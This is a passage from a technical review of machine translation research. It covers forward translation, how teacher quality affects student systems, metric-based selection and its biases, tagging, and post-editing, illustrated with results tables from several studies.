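They then compared three English–German systems that differ in how natural their output is. One was trained only on human-made pairs, another used a second model to rewrite its output to sound more natural, and a third was trained on back-translations as well as human-made pairs.

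| Measure | Human-made pairs only | Rewritten output | With back-translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adequacy rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, ordinary references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Ordinary BLEU ranked the system with the lowest human rating first, while BLEU with paraphrased references ranked the systems in the same order as the judges. But the score differences with paraphrased references are tiny, and the comparison covers only three systems. None of them was trained on forward translations, so we can only predict that paraphrased references would reduce the BLEU gains from that method too.

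Bogoychev and Sennrich's target-original results partly test this prediction. Forward translation still gained 1.4 points there, compared with 2.0 on source-original text, even though the references were original English and the topics came from English-language news. Its gains therefore don't come only from producing output that resembles translated text.

Judges gave the paraphrased WMT references 81.8 out of 100 for adequacy, or how well they preserved the source's meaning, compared with 85.3 for the ordinary references. Paraphrasing may have lost some meaning, but Freitag and colleagues suspect that literal translations are also easier to check against the source. If so, human adequacy ratings may favor literal systems, including those trained on forward translations.

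### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

WMT now relies more on human judges. Professional annotators judged the systems in its 2025 general translation task, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025). The organizers had first published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), warning that it might be biased and that the human results would replace it. For 2026, WMT dropped the preliminary ranking and promised human evaluation of all systems except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026).

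Human evaluation does not automatically detect translationese, because the usual method gives most weight to meaning. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors as minor or major, then score the translation from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe the points on this scale by how much meaning the translation preserves.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists reassess English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test, scoring accuracy and fluency separately. The table shows the scores for the human reference and the three systems with the highest accuracy.

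| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Human reference | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 |

Two systems were more accurate than the human translator, but none was as fluent. Claude 3.5 was more than eight points behind in fluency. The linguists also found many errors that the original annotators had missed, marking 4.66 per passage compared with 0.65. They spent a median of over six minutes on each translation, while the original annotators had spent 34 seconds. Errors of form, such as unnatural phrasing, were about twice as common as errors of meaning but less severe on average.

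Popov and colleagues studied only one language pair and did not examine how these systems, now two years old, were trained. Their results still matter for forward translation because a student that reproduces its teacher's meaning and stiff style could do well in an evaluation that mostly measures accuracy.

Some recent work measures naturalness directly. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate seven-point scale whose top grade requires text "indistinguishable from original target-language writing". *Translationese-index* (2025) proposes a measure, based on likelihood ratios, of how strongly a text shows translationese, instead of only classifying it as translated or original.

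Metrics without references avoid the bias that Freitag and colleagues found, but they can be biased in other ways. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), scores from a language model given no reference had correlations of at least 0.73 with native speakers' judgments in five languages, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for COMET and ChrF++. But *North Small Translate* (2026) warns that on WMT's 2024 test, which strong systems have nearly solved for widely used languages, differences in xCOMET scores reflect the metric's bias toward certain words more than translation errors.

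References are changing in a way that could favor forward translation. WMT encouraged translators to edit machine output for its 2026 references, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. According to WMT's page on automatic evaluation, all existing references are either edited machine translations or "pseudo-references", machine translations that software has selected and checked.

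Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built pseudo-references for 16 language pairs. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and automatic metrics chose one translation of each. At first, a language check flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, and most of these flags were correct. Many of the flagged translations were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian, and the metrics had rated them above correct translations. Adding a penalty for the wrong language solved this. Human annotators later scored the pseudo-references about as high as the strongest competing systems for some language pairs, but up to 17 ESA points lower for others.

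Kanojia and colleagues warn that any bias in the selection affects every evaluation that uses the references. For forward translation, the risk is that a student may have been trained on output from the same model that produced the reference. Gemini supplied 673 of the selected translations, and TranslateGemma, which was trained partly on an earlier Gemini model's translations, supplied 809. A student of either model could score well against these references by copying its teacher's tendencies, including its mistakes.

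## How much depends on the system that made the data

The judges who found forward-translated English less fluent rated only one system trained on forward translations, and a better teacher (the system that made the training data) might have raised their ratings. In the same study, Bogoychev and Sennrich varied the teacher for two other languages but measured the effect only with BLEU. Later studies used much stronger teachers, and some compared training on those teachers' translations with training on human ones.

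### Two teachers for Estonian and Finnish

The baseline systems learned from 0.9 million Estonian–English and 3.1 million Finnish–English sentence pairs. Bogoychev and Sennrich then added forward translations of 2.9 million Estonian or 14.5 million Finnish news sentences, or back-translations of the same number of English ones. They made each synthetic set twice, once with a recurrent network (an older architecture) and once with a Transformer. The systems trained on these sets were all Transformers. Their scores in the table are averages over the full test sets.

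| Language pair | Synthetic data | BLEU of the system that made it: weaker, better | Student's BLEU: weaker data, better data | Student's gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | forward | 15, 17 | 17.5, 20.7 | 1.6 |
| | back | 12, 18 | 20.3, 25.0 | 0.8 |
| Finnish–English | forward | 17, 23 | 19.7, 21.7 | 0.33 |
| | back | 17, 26 | 23.7, 24.8 | 0.12 |

For Estonian, a forward teacher that was 2 points better produced a student that was 3.2 points better, while a back-translation system that was 6 points better produced a student that was 4.7 points better. The student's gain per point of improvement in the system that made its data was therefore twice as large with forward translation. For Finnish, it was 2.7 times as large. We would expect this if errors do more harm in the target than in the source.

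Without synthetic data, the systems scored 19.6 for Estonian and 21.9 for Finnish. Forward translations from the weaker teacher lowered both scores by about two points. Forward translations from the better teacher raised the Estonian score by about one point and left the Finnish score almost unchanged. Even the weaker back-translations raised both scores.

On the source-original half of the test sets, forward translation was nearly three times as sensitive for Estonian and about four times for Finnish.

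These ratios are rough. Each direction had only two systems, and they differed in architecture as well as quality, so a Transformer student may learn more easily from another Transformer's output. The teachers' scores are also whole numbers, so the Estonian lead of 2 points could be anything from 1 to 3, which puts the ratio between one and five. The value of a better forward teacher also varied more between the two languages than between the two methods.

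In French–English, where the systems had 35.8 million real sentence pairs, the choice of teacher hardly affected the average score. The two forward teachers were about 1 BLEU apart, but their students both averaged 35.9. The better teacher's student scored 0.8 points higher than the other student on source-original text and 0.9 lower on target-original text.

No judge saw the Estonian or Finnish translations, or the output of the second French–English forward system. It is a reasonable guess that people would like forward translation better if the teacher were better, but the guess combines low fluency ratings for one French–English system with BLEU differences in other languages. BLEU scores are a poor substitute for the missing ratings because they had already conflicted with the judges' ratings of the French–English systems.

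### The teacher's lead over the student

A teacher can write excellent translations and still make a student worse. The data that de Gibert and colleagues made with GPT-4o shows this, because GPT-4o translates some of their seven languages much better than others. Native speakers rated 100 sentences in each of five languages. In Macedonian and Ukrainian, they gave more than 92% of the translations at least 80 points out of 100. In Georgian, they gave about 40% of them less than 40 points. (Some of the Georgian output was not translation at all. About 9,000 lines were remarks such as "You have been trained on data up until October 2023", which the researchers removed.)

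They used these translations to continue training two existing systems, OPUS-MT and Meta's NLLB, which covers 200 languages. The table gives ChrF scores on FLORES-200, a general test set unrelated to the parliamentary speeches in the training data.

| Translation from English into | OPUS-MT: before | After | NLLB: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 55.0 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 41.6 | 52.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
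| Icelandic | 52.0 | 53.8 | 48.0 | 52.9 |
| Georgian | 42.7 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Macedonian | 64.5 | 62.0 | 60.1 | 62.3 |
| Somali | 44.2 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Ukrainian | 60.1 | 57.0 | 54.4 | 57.1 |

The best-rated translations, in Macedonian and Ukrainian, made OPUS-MT worse, while the poorly rated Georgian ones raised its score by 7.5 points. The gain seems to depend on how much better the teacher is than the student. In a small pilot test, GPT-4o led OPUS-MT by 9.8 points for Scottish Gaelic, 2.6 for Icelandic and 2.3 for Basque. After training, OPUS-MT gained 10.5, 1.8 and 0.7 points respectively.

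The two systems also ended up with almost the same scores. Before the extra training, they differed by 1.7 to 8.3 points. Afterward, they differed by less than one point in every language except Georgian. Training on the same Macedonian translations raised the weaker system's score and lowered the stronger one's, both to about 62.

De Gibert and colleagues think that OPUS-MT, which had already been trained on plenty of real Macedonian and Ukrainian data, overfitted to the synthetic examples. The narrow subject matter may also have contributed, since a system trained only on parliamentary speeches could get worse at translating other text even if its training translations were perfect. This couldn't be tested because there were no human translations of the speeches. The native speakers rated only GPT-4o's translations, not those of the systems trained on them.

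A developer should therefore compare the teacher and student on leaflets. If the student already writes *Pen*, training it on translations from a teacher that writes *Stift* will make its leaflet translations worse, even if the teacher is better in general.

### Training on a model's best translations

A developer can also get better targets from the same teacher. If a system translates a sentence many times with some randomness, a few of the results are usually better than the one it would normally give. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, drew 256 translations of each sentence and trained on the best one, which they chose in one of two ways:

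$$h_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y \in H} u(h, y) \qquad\qquad h_{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} u(h, x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of 256 translations, $x$ is the source sentence and $u$ is a learned metric. The first method, minimum Bayes risk (MBR), compares each translation with all the others as references and picks the one that agrees best with them. This takes about 65,000 comparisons per sentence. The second, quality estimation (QE), compares each translation only with the source, which takes 256 comparisons.

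MBR and QE can handle a repeated mistake differently. Suppose 60% of the translations call an injection pen *Stift*, which is wrong, and 40% use the correct term, *Pen*. If the metric gives 1 to two translations that share the term and 0.8 to two that don't, a translation with *Stift* averages 0.92 and one with *Pen* averages 0.88, so MBR keeps the mistake. QE can choose *Pen*, but only if its metric scores the correct term higher.

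Both metrics were trained on human ratings. A system that trains on its own best-scored translations therefore gets some outside information about quality, which plain self-training lacks.

The student was an English–German system trained on 89 million sentence pairs, some of them back-translated. It scored 57.79 on an older version of COMET before further training. The researchers then trained it on either about 30,000 news sentences that also had human translations or 200,000 web sentences that had none. PaLM 2, a large language model from Google, was a second, stronger teacher.

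| Target translations | News sentences | Web sentences | Web sentences, after human translations of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 60.95 | – | – |
| student's own, beam search | 57.08 | – | 60.06 |
| student's own, MBR | 58.02 | 59.94 | 61.49 |
| student's own, QE | 59.63 | 60.49 | 61.11 |
| PaLM 2, MBR | – | 63.51 | 63.62 |
| PaLM 2, QE | – | 62.34 | 62.35 |

When the system trained on its own beam-search translations, it lost 0.7 points on the news sentences, and 0.9 on the web sentences after it had already learned from human translations. The objection holds in this case, which is the simplest form of adapting a finished system to its own output, although the English–Hindi system that Gain and colleagues adapted to shoppers' questions improved. Choosing the best-scored translation of the same news sentences produced a gain of up to 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 from human translations.

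The result was different for English–Japanese. Trained on the same 1,000 sentences, the system scored 51.39 with those of its own translations that quality estimation (QE) rated best, and 50.96 with human translations. Both the difference and the training set are small.

Nine professional translators marked errors in the English–German output of five systems. Each major error counted for 5 points, each minor error for 1, and each minor punctuation error for 0.1.

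| System | COMET (higher is better) | Translators' error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 57.79 | 1.422 |
| Same system, choosing the best of 256 translations by QE | 59.21 | 1.289 |
| Trained on human translations | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| Then on its own best translations | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| Or then on PaLM 2's best translations | 62.35 | 1.085 |

This is the closest thing to a direct test of teacher quality with human judges, and the systems ranked in the expected order. Both systems trained on machine translations made fewer errors than the one trained only on human translations. With PaLM 2 as the teacher, the improvement was 0.098 points, or about one fewer minor error in every ten segments.

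But the translators saw very little difference between the two teachers. Replacing the student's own translations with PaLM 2's improved the error score by only 0.014, about one minor error in 70 segments. COMET scores showed the opposite pattern, with a gain of 0.16 from the student's own translations and another 1.24 from switching to PaLM 2. If the translators are right, careful selection mattered more here than the strength of the teacher.

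### Stronger teachers against human translations

If a student fits whatever targets it gets, a strong teacher's translations should even be better training data than human ones. Human translators make mistakes, vary in how carefully they work, and can translate only so much. A large language model can translate any amount of source text, and software can discard its worse translations.

The PaLM 2 results support this. Students trained on no human translations from the news set scored 62.34 and 63.51, above the 60.95 of the system trained on human translations. For Japanese, the gap was almost ten points, at 60.63 against 50.96. However, the PaLM 2 data covered far more sentences, 200,000 compared with 30,000 for German and 1,000 for Japanese. Finkelstein and colleagues had also trained PaLM 2 on the human translations first, so the students benefited from those indirectly. The comparison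 is still realistic for a developer, because source text is easy to get, but it can't show that PaLM 2's translation of a given sentence is a better target than a translator's. The translators also never rated these students. Both systems trained on machine translations in their test had been trained on human translations first.

Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024), in *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, removed that indirect help. Instead of training PaLM 2, they gave it five example translations in the prompt, had it translate news text 512 times, and kept the best result. They also made a version of the data with greedy decoding. They trained students with 602 million parameters from scratch, either on this data or on the pairs WMT supplied in 2023, which come mostly from the web. The scores are from a newer version of COMET.

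| Training data | Number of examples | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT pairs | 296 million | 78.79 | 82.41 |
| Best WMT sentence pairs, according to a metric | 1 million | 43.18 | 57.27 |
| PaLM 2, greedy, sentences and passages | under 2 million | 81.67 | 83.30 |
| PaLM 2, best passages by QE | 0.8 to 0.9 million | 80.62 | 82.33 |
| PaLM 2, best sentences by MBR | 1 million | 72.05 | 80.55 |

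Students trained on the greedy translations beat those trained on more than 150 times as many web pairs, but part of the advantage comes from the length of the examples. The English–German test consists of whole paragraphs, while most of the WMT data consists of single sentences. Students trained only on single sentences from PaLM 2 did worse than those trained on the full WMT data in both directions. Web pairs are also a weak baseline, because they include sentences that don't match and, as Thompson and colleagues found, a lot of machine translation. We can therefore infer little from this result about careful human translations.

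The value of forward translations also depends on which system made them and what text it translated. De Gibert and colleagues trained small systems from scratch and, in all three languages they compared, got better results with sentence pairs from the web than with GPT-4o's translations of parliamentary speeches. The lead was 0.7 points for Icelandic, 1.6 for Basque and 4.4 for Macedonian. Training on both together gave better results than training on either alone.

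Even PaLM 2 improved when trained on its own best translations. Its COMET score rose from 84.54 to 85.64 for English–German and from 85.36 to 86.26 for German–English. A strong model can therefore produce better training data for a student model than its normal output. But Finkelstein and colleagues measured these gains only with automatic metrics, and no one has checked them with human judges.

### How good the human translations are

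The argument for strong teachers depends on human references now being worse than the best machine translations. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared the FLORES-200 references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter language model adapted to translation. It scored them with two metrics, both large COMET models that need no reference. For translation from five languages into English, GPT-4 averaged 89.2 on one metric and the references 85.3. On the other, GPT-4 averaged 94.7 and the references 88.8.

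These figures are less damning than they look because professional translators created FLORES-200 by translating English text into the other languages. In a test of Chinese-to-English translation, the reference is therefore the original English sentence, and the Chinese input is the translation.

Xu and colleagues give the English sentence "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference. Michel Martelly was president of Haiti, and the CEP is the country's electoral council, so the sentence means that he was on his fifth council. The Chinese translator spelled out the council's name and wrote that Martelly had been selected for it five times. GPT-4 translated the Chinese faithfully, including the mistake. Xu and colleagues judge its version superior because the English leaves out the full name, but the English sentence was the correct original and the translator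 had added the name.

From English into the other languages, the references are real human translations, and they scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on both metrics (87.9 against 87.3 and 94.4 against 94.2). On WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022, whose input was not translated, GPT-4 was ahead in both directions, by 2.5 and 3.6 points into English but only about 0.4 out of English.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether such translations make better training targets. For each FLORES sentence, they chose the highest-scoring translation from the reference, GPT-4's output and ALMA's output. The reference scored highest for 17 to 27% of sentences, depending on the language. They then trained ALMA, which had already been trained on human translations, on the chosen translations. Its score on one of the metrics rose from 86.7 to 88.4 for translation into English but fell from 92.8 to 92.5 for translation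 out of English.

A different loss worked better. It also uses the lowest-scoring translation of each sentence, $y_l$, alongside the highest-scoring one, $y_w$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is set to 0.1. The first term falls as the model gives the better translation more probability relative to the worse one. The last term is the ordinary loss on the better translation. With this loss, the scores rose to 89.1 for translation into English and 94.1 for translation out of English. So most of the gain out of English came from learning what to avoid, which a model cannot learn from ordinary forward translation.

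Four bilingual speakers confirmed the improvement on 400 Chinese–English sentences, giving the model an average score of 5.16 out of 6, up from 4.86 before. They rated only the model and its earlier version, not the references or a model trained on references alone for the same number of steps.

Better evidence about references comes from WMT, where professionals rate human translations alongside machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's detailed error annotations from 2022 to 2024. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. For English–Spanish, it ranked eighth of 15.

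Kim and colleagues also found at least one marked error in 19 to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. That percentage depends as much on the annotators as on the translators. The 2022 English–Chinese reference ranked first even though 86% of its segments had a marked error, while the English–Spanish reference that ranked eighth had errors marked in only 19%.

Kocmi reports similar results for 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 language pairs, and human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15. The results varied widely by language. Gemini scored 83.4 out of 100 for translation into Russian, compared with 70.5 for the human translation. The human translation into Icelandic scored 87.5, compared with 77.6 for Gemini and 68.0 for GPT-4.1. Human translations also led for Estonian and Japanese.

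A developer could therefore reasonably prefer Gemini's translations to WMT-style references as targets for Russian, but not for Icelandic. Kocmi notes that WMT's translations aren't necessarily revised as much as high-stakes translations, so a published medical leaflet should be better than the references that these systems beat.

### Whether a strong teacher makes the output more natural

None of these comparisons measured whether students of strong teachers produce more natural translations. The error scores Finkelstein and colleagues collected in 2023 combine errors of meaning and style, so a student could improve its total by fixing only the errors of meaning. The WMT scores have the same weakness. Translations of literary texts got the highest ratings in 2025, and Kocmi suggests that annotators who look for errors may reward a text that has none, even if it loses the author's voice.

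A more accurate teacher isn't always a more natural one. In the ratings by Popov and colleagues, Claude 3.5 beat the human translator on accuracy but was far behind on fluency. When Li and colleagues asked people to rank students by naturalness, GPT-4's translations proved hardly better as training targets than human ones, but human translations polished by GPT-4 were clearly better.

Selecting translations by score might reduce translationese. When Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag looked through their data, the best-scored translations seemed freer than the greedy ones, and the researchers suspected that this made the freer translations harder for a small student to learn. Students did better when they learned from the greedy translations first and the freer ones second, with a COMET score of 82.78 for English–German compared with 81.48 in the reverse order. If the freer translations are also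 more natural, a strong teacher could use selection to reduce translationese that ordinary decoding would pass on. But the researchers judged the translations by reading examples and did not measure how literal or natural either set was. A translation can also score well on a metric without being one that readers would prefer.

The WMT 2026 test is unlikely to settle the question because it has no unaided human translations to judge a system's style against.

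## Reducing inherited errors

A developer who cannot get a better teacher can clean the teacher's translations before training, change how the student trains on them, or correct the student's output afterward. Most of these remedies work on occasional mistakes. A mistake the teacher makes every time, such as translating the word for an injection pen as *Stift*, is hard to remove without information the teacher lacks.

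### Filtering the translations

The simplest filter keeps only the translations to which the teacher gave a high probability. This can make a systematic error worse. In the 400 leaflet sentences, the teacher used *Stift* 360 times and *Pen* 40 times. If it gave *Stift* a high probability and *Pen* a low one, the filter discards the 40 correct translations and keeps the 360 wrong ones. Perplexity filters carry a similar risk for rare terms.

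Other filters use a second model. *A Hybrid Approach for Improved Low Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that selecting self-training data by automatic quality estimation worked better than using all of it. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) describes choosing among candidates with a noisy-channel model, which also scores how well the source can be predicted from the translation. According to the paper, self-training should add most to back-translation when target-language text is scarce, when the source text is closer to the test domain, and when the method of choosing translations works better than taking the likeliest next word. The last condition matters because the student can already pick the likeliest next word by itself.

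A developer can also translate each translation back and compare the result with the source. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References* (2026) tests this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The 20% of translations that scored worst on this check contained 67.1% of the major errors. But only 23.2% of that group had a major error, so a filter that removed the whole group would discard about three good translations for every bad one. The sample also contained unusually many risky translations. A score that takes less computation, based on unusual source wording and comparison with other systems' output, did about as well.

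This check should catch a missing "28 days". It would miss *Stift*, which a German–English system turns straight back into "pen".

Agreement between several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each mistranslate 20% of terms, independently of one another. At least two of them are wrong about a term in

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$$

of cases, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If all three learned the same wrong terms from news text, the rate stays at 20%.

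A term list works better for systematic errors. A translator who checks the teacher's usual translation of each common term will notice *Stift* at once, and one entry in the list can correct all 360 cases. The replacement is easy here because both nouns are masculine, but other terms may need a different article. Someone must also exclude sentences where "pen" means a writing instrument.

### Selecting by a learned metric

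Finkelstein and colleagues found that a system can improve by training on whichever of its own translations a learned metric scores highest. But selecting this way also favors whatever the metric wrongly rewards.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used Gemini 1.0 Pro to translate each sentence 128 times, then picked one translation with each of many metrics. Raters marked errors in the chosen translations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by a single learned metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, and sometimes significantly worse, even when other learned metrics showed a clear improvement.

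The texts most like a leaflet in their test were a set of Chinese manuals. The table gives the raters' error points for the English translations (lower is better). The total also includes other errors, such as wrong terminology.

| How the translation was chosen | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.38 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| MetricX, comparing candidates with one another | 2.19 | 0.29 | 2.60 |
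| MetricX-QE, comparing candidates with the source | 2.46 | 0.37 | 2.98 |
| COMET-22 | 1.50 | 0.43 | 2.01 |
| Best average rank across several metrics | 0.96 | 0.51 | 1.58 |
| (human translation) | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Only MetricX's total differs significantly from that of greedy decoding, so the exact order means little. Across all six language pairs, though, the average-rank method was the best overall and significantly better than greedy decoding.

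Kovacs and colleagues give an example of how an error that a metric misses can get into the training data. A customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese reply is that it has not and can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL instead produced a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". Two other metrics scored that translation lower than the greedy one, which is why combining metrics can help. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is comparing candidates only with one another, which favors mistakes that are common among them.

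These results conflict with those of Finkelstein and colleagues, whose translators found fewer errors after selection by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came mostly from better fluency and style, and that little is left to gain now that language models write fluently. Their study used one model, with one rater per translation, and did not train a student on the selected translations. If a developer did, the mistake about stock would become a training target.

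Students trained on metric-selected data are also hard to evaluate. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for cases where developers use the same metric, or a related one, to build a system and to evaluate it. They trained a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from 10 million, either at random or by one of three metrics. These are the English–Chinese results, with metrics that need no reference except for chrF:

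| Pairs chosen by | CometKiwi (higher is better) | XCOMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| XCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

Each learned metric gives its best score to the student trained on the pairs that metric selected. Nearly all the scores are better than those from random selection, so filtering probably helped, but we can't tell from them which filter was best. The pairs came from existing collections, not from forward translation, and nobody rated the students' output.

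Using a different learned metric for evaluation doesn't solve the problem, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data. In WMT's 2024 test, a system that used COMET to pick its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges. Pombal and colleagues propose correcting a metric's score by predicting it from other metrics, using translations that the metric did not influence. For comparisons among strong systems, the correction raised agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685.

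### Accuracy against naturalness

Even using a metric without blind spots might not produce natural text. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that a system usually cannot reach the best possible accuracy and perfect naturalness at the same time.

They measure accuracy by comparing each translation with the source or a reference. Naturalness is a property of the system's whole output. Let $Q$ be the distribution of everything the system writes, $R$ the distribution of text first written in the target language, and $D$ a distance between them that is zero only when they are identical. Naturalness is then $-D(Q,R)$. The best accuracy available to a system with a naturalness of at least $N$ is

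$$A(N) = \max_{\text{systems with } -D(Q,R)\,\ge\, N} \text{accuracy}.$$

Raising $N$ rules out some systems and adds none, so $A(N)$ can only fall or stay level. For many distances, the curve also bends downward. If a coin toss decides which of two systems translates each sentence, the mixture has their average accuracy and is at least as natural as their average, so the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Near either end of the curve, a small further gain in accuracy or naturalness can therefore require a large loss in the other.

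So far the curve could still be flat, and the argument that it falls is less formal. The most accurate system's output depends on what people write in the source language, and there is no reason to expect that output to match original target-language text exactly. For example, the teacher in *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* is a woman. The natural translation, "My teacher is nice", loses this, and "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd.

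Flamich and colleagues estimated the curve by generating 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence and picking the best one under different weightings of accuracy and perplexity. The curve falls and bends as predicted, but choosing by a weighted sum gives that shape whenever the two scores conflict. The human ratings from WMT 2024 are better evidence. Accuracy and fluency rose together among weaker systems, so a weak student can still improve on both, but they moved in opposite directions among the strongest systems, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese.

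The COMET-tuned system in that test was accurate but less fluent, whereas Kovacs and colleagues mostly saw accuracy suffer when they used a metric to choose translations. It is therefore hard to predict whether relying on a metric will harm accuracy or fluency, and a single score can hide the harm. Flamich and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and naturalness separately, and note that factual texts call for more weight on accuracy, which certainly applies to a leaflet.

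### Tags and requests for a natural style

Developers can mark synthetic training pairs with a tag, a special token. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier introduced this for back-translation in 2019. Adding noise to back-translated sentences was already known to help. According to *Monolingual Data*, an online guide to the research, Caswell and colleagues argued that noise works by flagging the data as synthetic. A tag does this directly. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) cites Marie and colleagues (2020) for the explanation that tags help a model recognize noisy data and avoid overfitting to it.

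In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), tagged back-translation scored 1.88 BLEU points higher than ordinary back-translation on English–German data but 0.23 points lower on Vietnamese–English.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that tagging forward translations made no real difference to their English–German system, which scored 20.98 without tags and 21.02 with them. Training on the synthetic pairs first and the real pairs last gave 21.31, while ending on synthetic pairs hurt performance.

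Tags help less when the synthetic text is on the target side. In back-translation, the tag marks synthetic input, and real input arrives without it. In forward translation, omitting the tag prompts the student to write as it learned to from real pairs. If no real pair mentions an injection pen, omitting the tag does not help the student produce *Pen*.

Tags can help more with style. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict whether the French side of a sentence pair was original French or a translation. They used its predictions to tag 41 million English–French pairs and trained one system on all of them. At test time, the tag lets a user choose either style, including natural French from natural English, a combination the training data lacked.

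| System, on source-original text | BLEU | Adequacy rating (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without tags | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Tagged, asked for translated style | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Tagged, asked for natural style | 41.5 | 4.72 |

French speakers rated the natural version more fluent than the untagged system's in 31.9% of comparisons and less fluent in 26.6%. For "tax free", the untagged system wrote the literal *libre d'impôt*, while the natural version used *pas imposable* ("not taxable"), which is more common in French documents. The raters agreed only weakly on fluency, but the results are still direct evidence that one system can learn both styles and keep them separate.

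The method depends on accurate tags. When Riley and colleagues replaced the classifier with a rule based on sentence length, some BLEU scores fell by about seven points. For English–German, tagging did not improve BLEU even when the requested style matched that of the references, and they collected no human ratings for that language pair.

A developer could tag forward translations as translated text and tag back-translated pairs as natural text, since their targets are original German. This might keep the teacher's style out of the output, but the student needs original German leaflets to learn the natural style. None of these studies tried this tagging for adaptation.

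### Frozen decoders and mixed data

Zhang and Zong suggested freezing the decoder on synthetic pairs, so that only the encoder, which processes the source, learns from them. This could protect the student's style, but it protects less against wrong terms, since the encoder can still learn to represent "pen" in a way that makes the decoder produce *Stift*. Zhang and Zong's main results do not separate the effect of freezing from that of the added data. Most large language models have no separate encoder, so the method does not apply directly to them.

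Mixing in back-translations gives the student real target text to learn from. In *Exploiting Monolingual Data at Scale for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) first trained a model on real pairs, 60 million forward translations and 60 million back-translations, adding noise to the synthetic pairs' source sentences. They then continued training on real pairs and 40 million new synthetic pairs without noise. On the 2019 English–German test, BLEU was 40.3 without synthetic data, 39.8 with back-translation alone, 41.2 after the first stage of the combined method and 43.8 after the second.

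The combined method also used eight times as much synthetic data as the system with back-translation alone, and its second stage used better teachers, so the mixture does not explain the whole gain. Wu and colleagues base their comparison on BLEU, which tends to favor forward translation on source-original tests such as the 2019 one.

A term like *Pen* has to be more common than *Stift* in the combined data. If 360 forward translations use *Stift* and 40 use *Pen*, the developer would need more than 320 sentences from German leaflets in which *Pen* translates back as "pen". Sentences where the reverse system writes "device" instead do not help.

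Abdulmumin and colleagues used forward translation only to improve the English–German system that made their back-translations. The final German–English student scored 27.87 BLEU, compared with 25.87 when the original English–German system made the back-translations. The mistakes of forward translation reach that student only in its input, where they do less harm.

### Rewriting the output

Automatic post-editing uses a second model to correct finished translations. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) trained such a model without human corrections. They translated original German sentences into English and back, then trained the post-editor to turn the result into the original sentence. They had 216.5 million German sentences, but training on 24 million gave similar BLEU scores.

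The table shows the results for English–German on source-original text. Crowd workers rated fluency from 1 to 5 and judged whether each translation contradicted its source.

| System and test year | BLEU: before | After | Fluency: before | After | No contradiction: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
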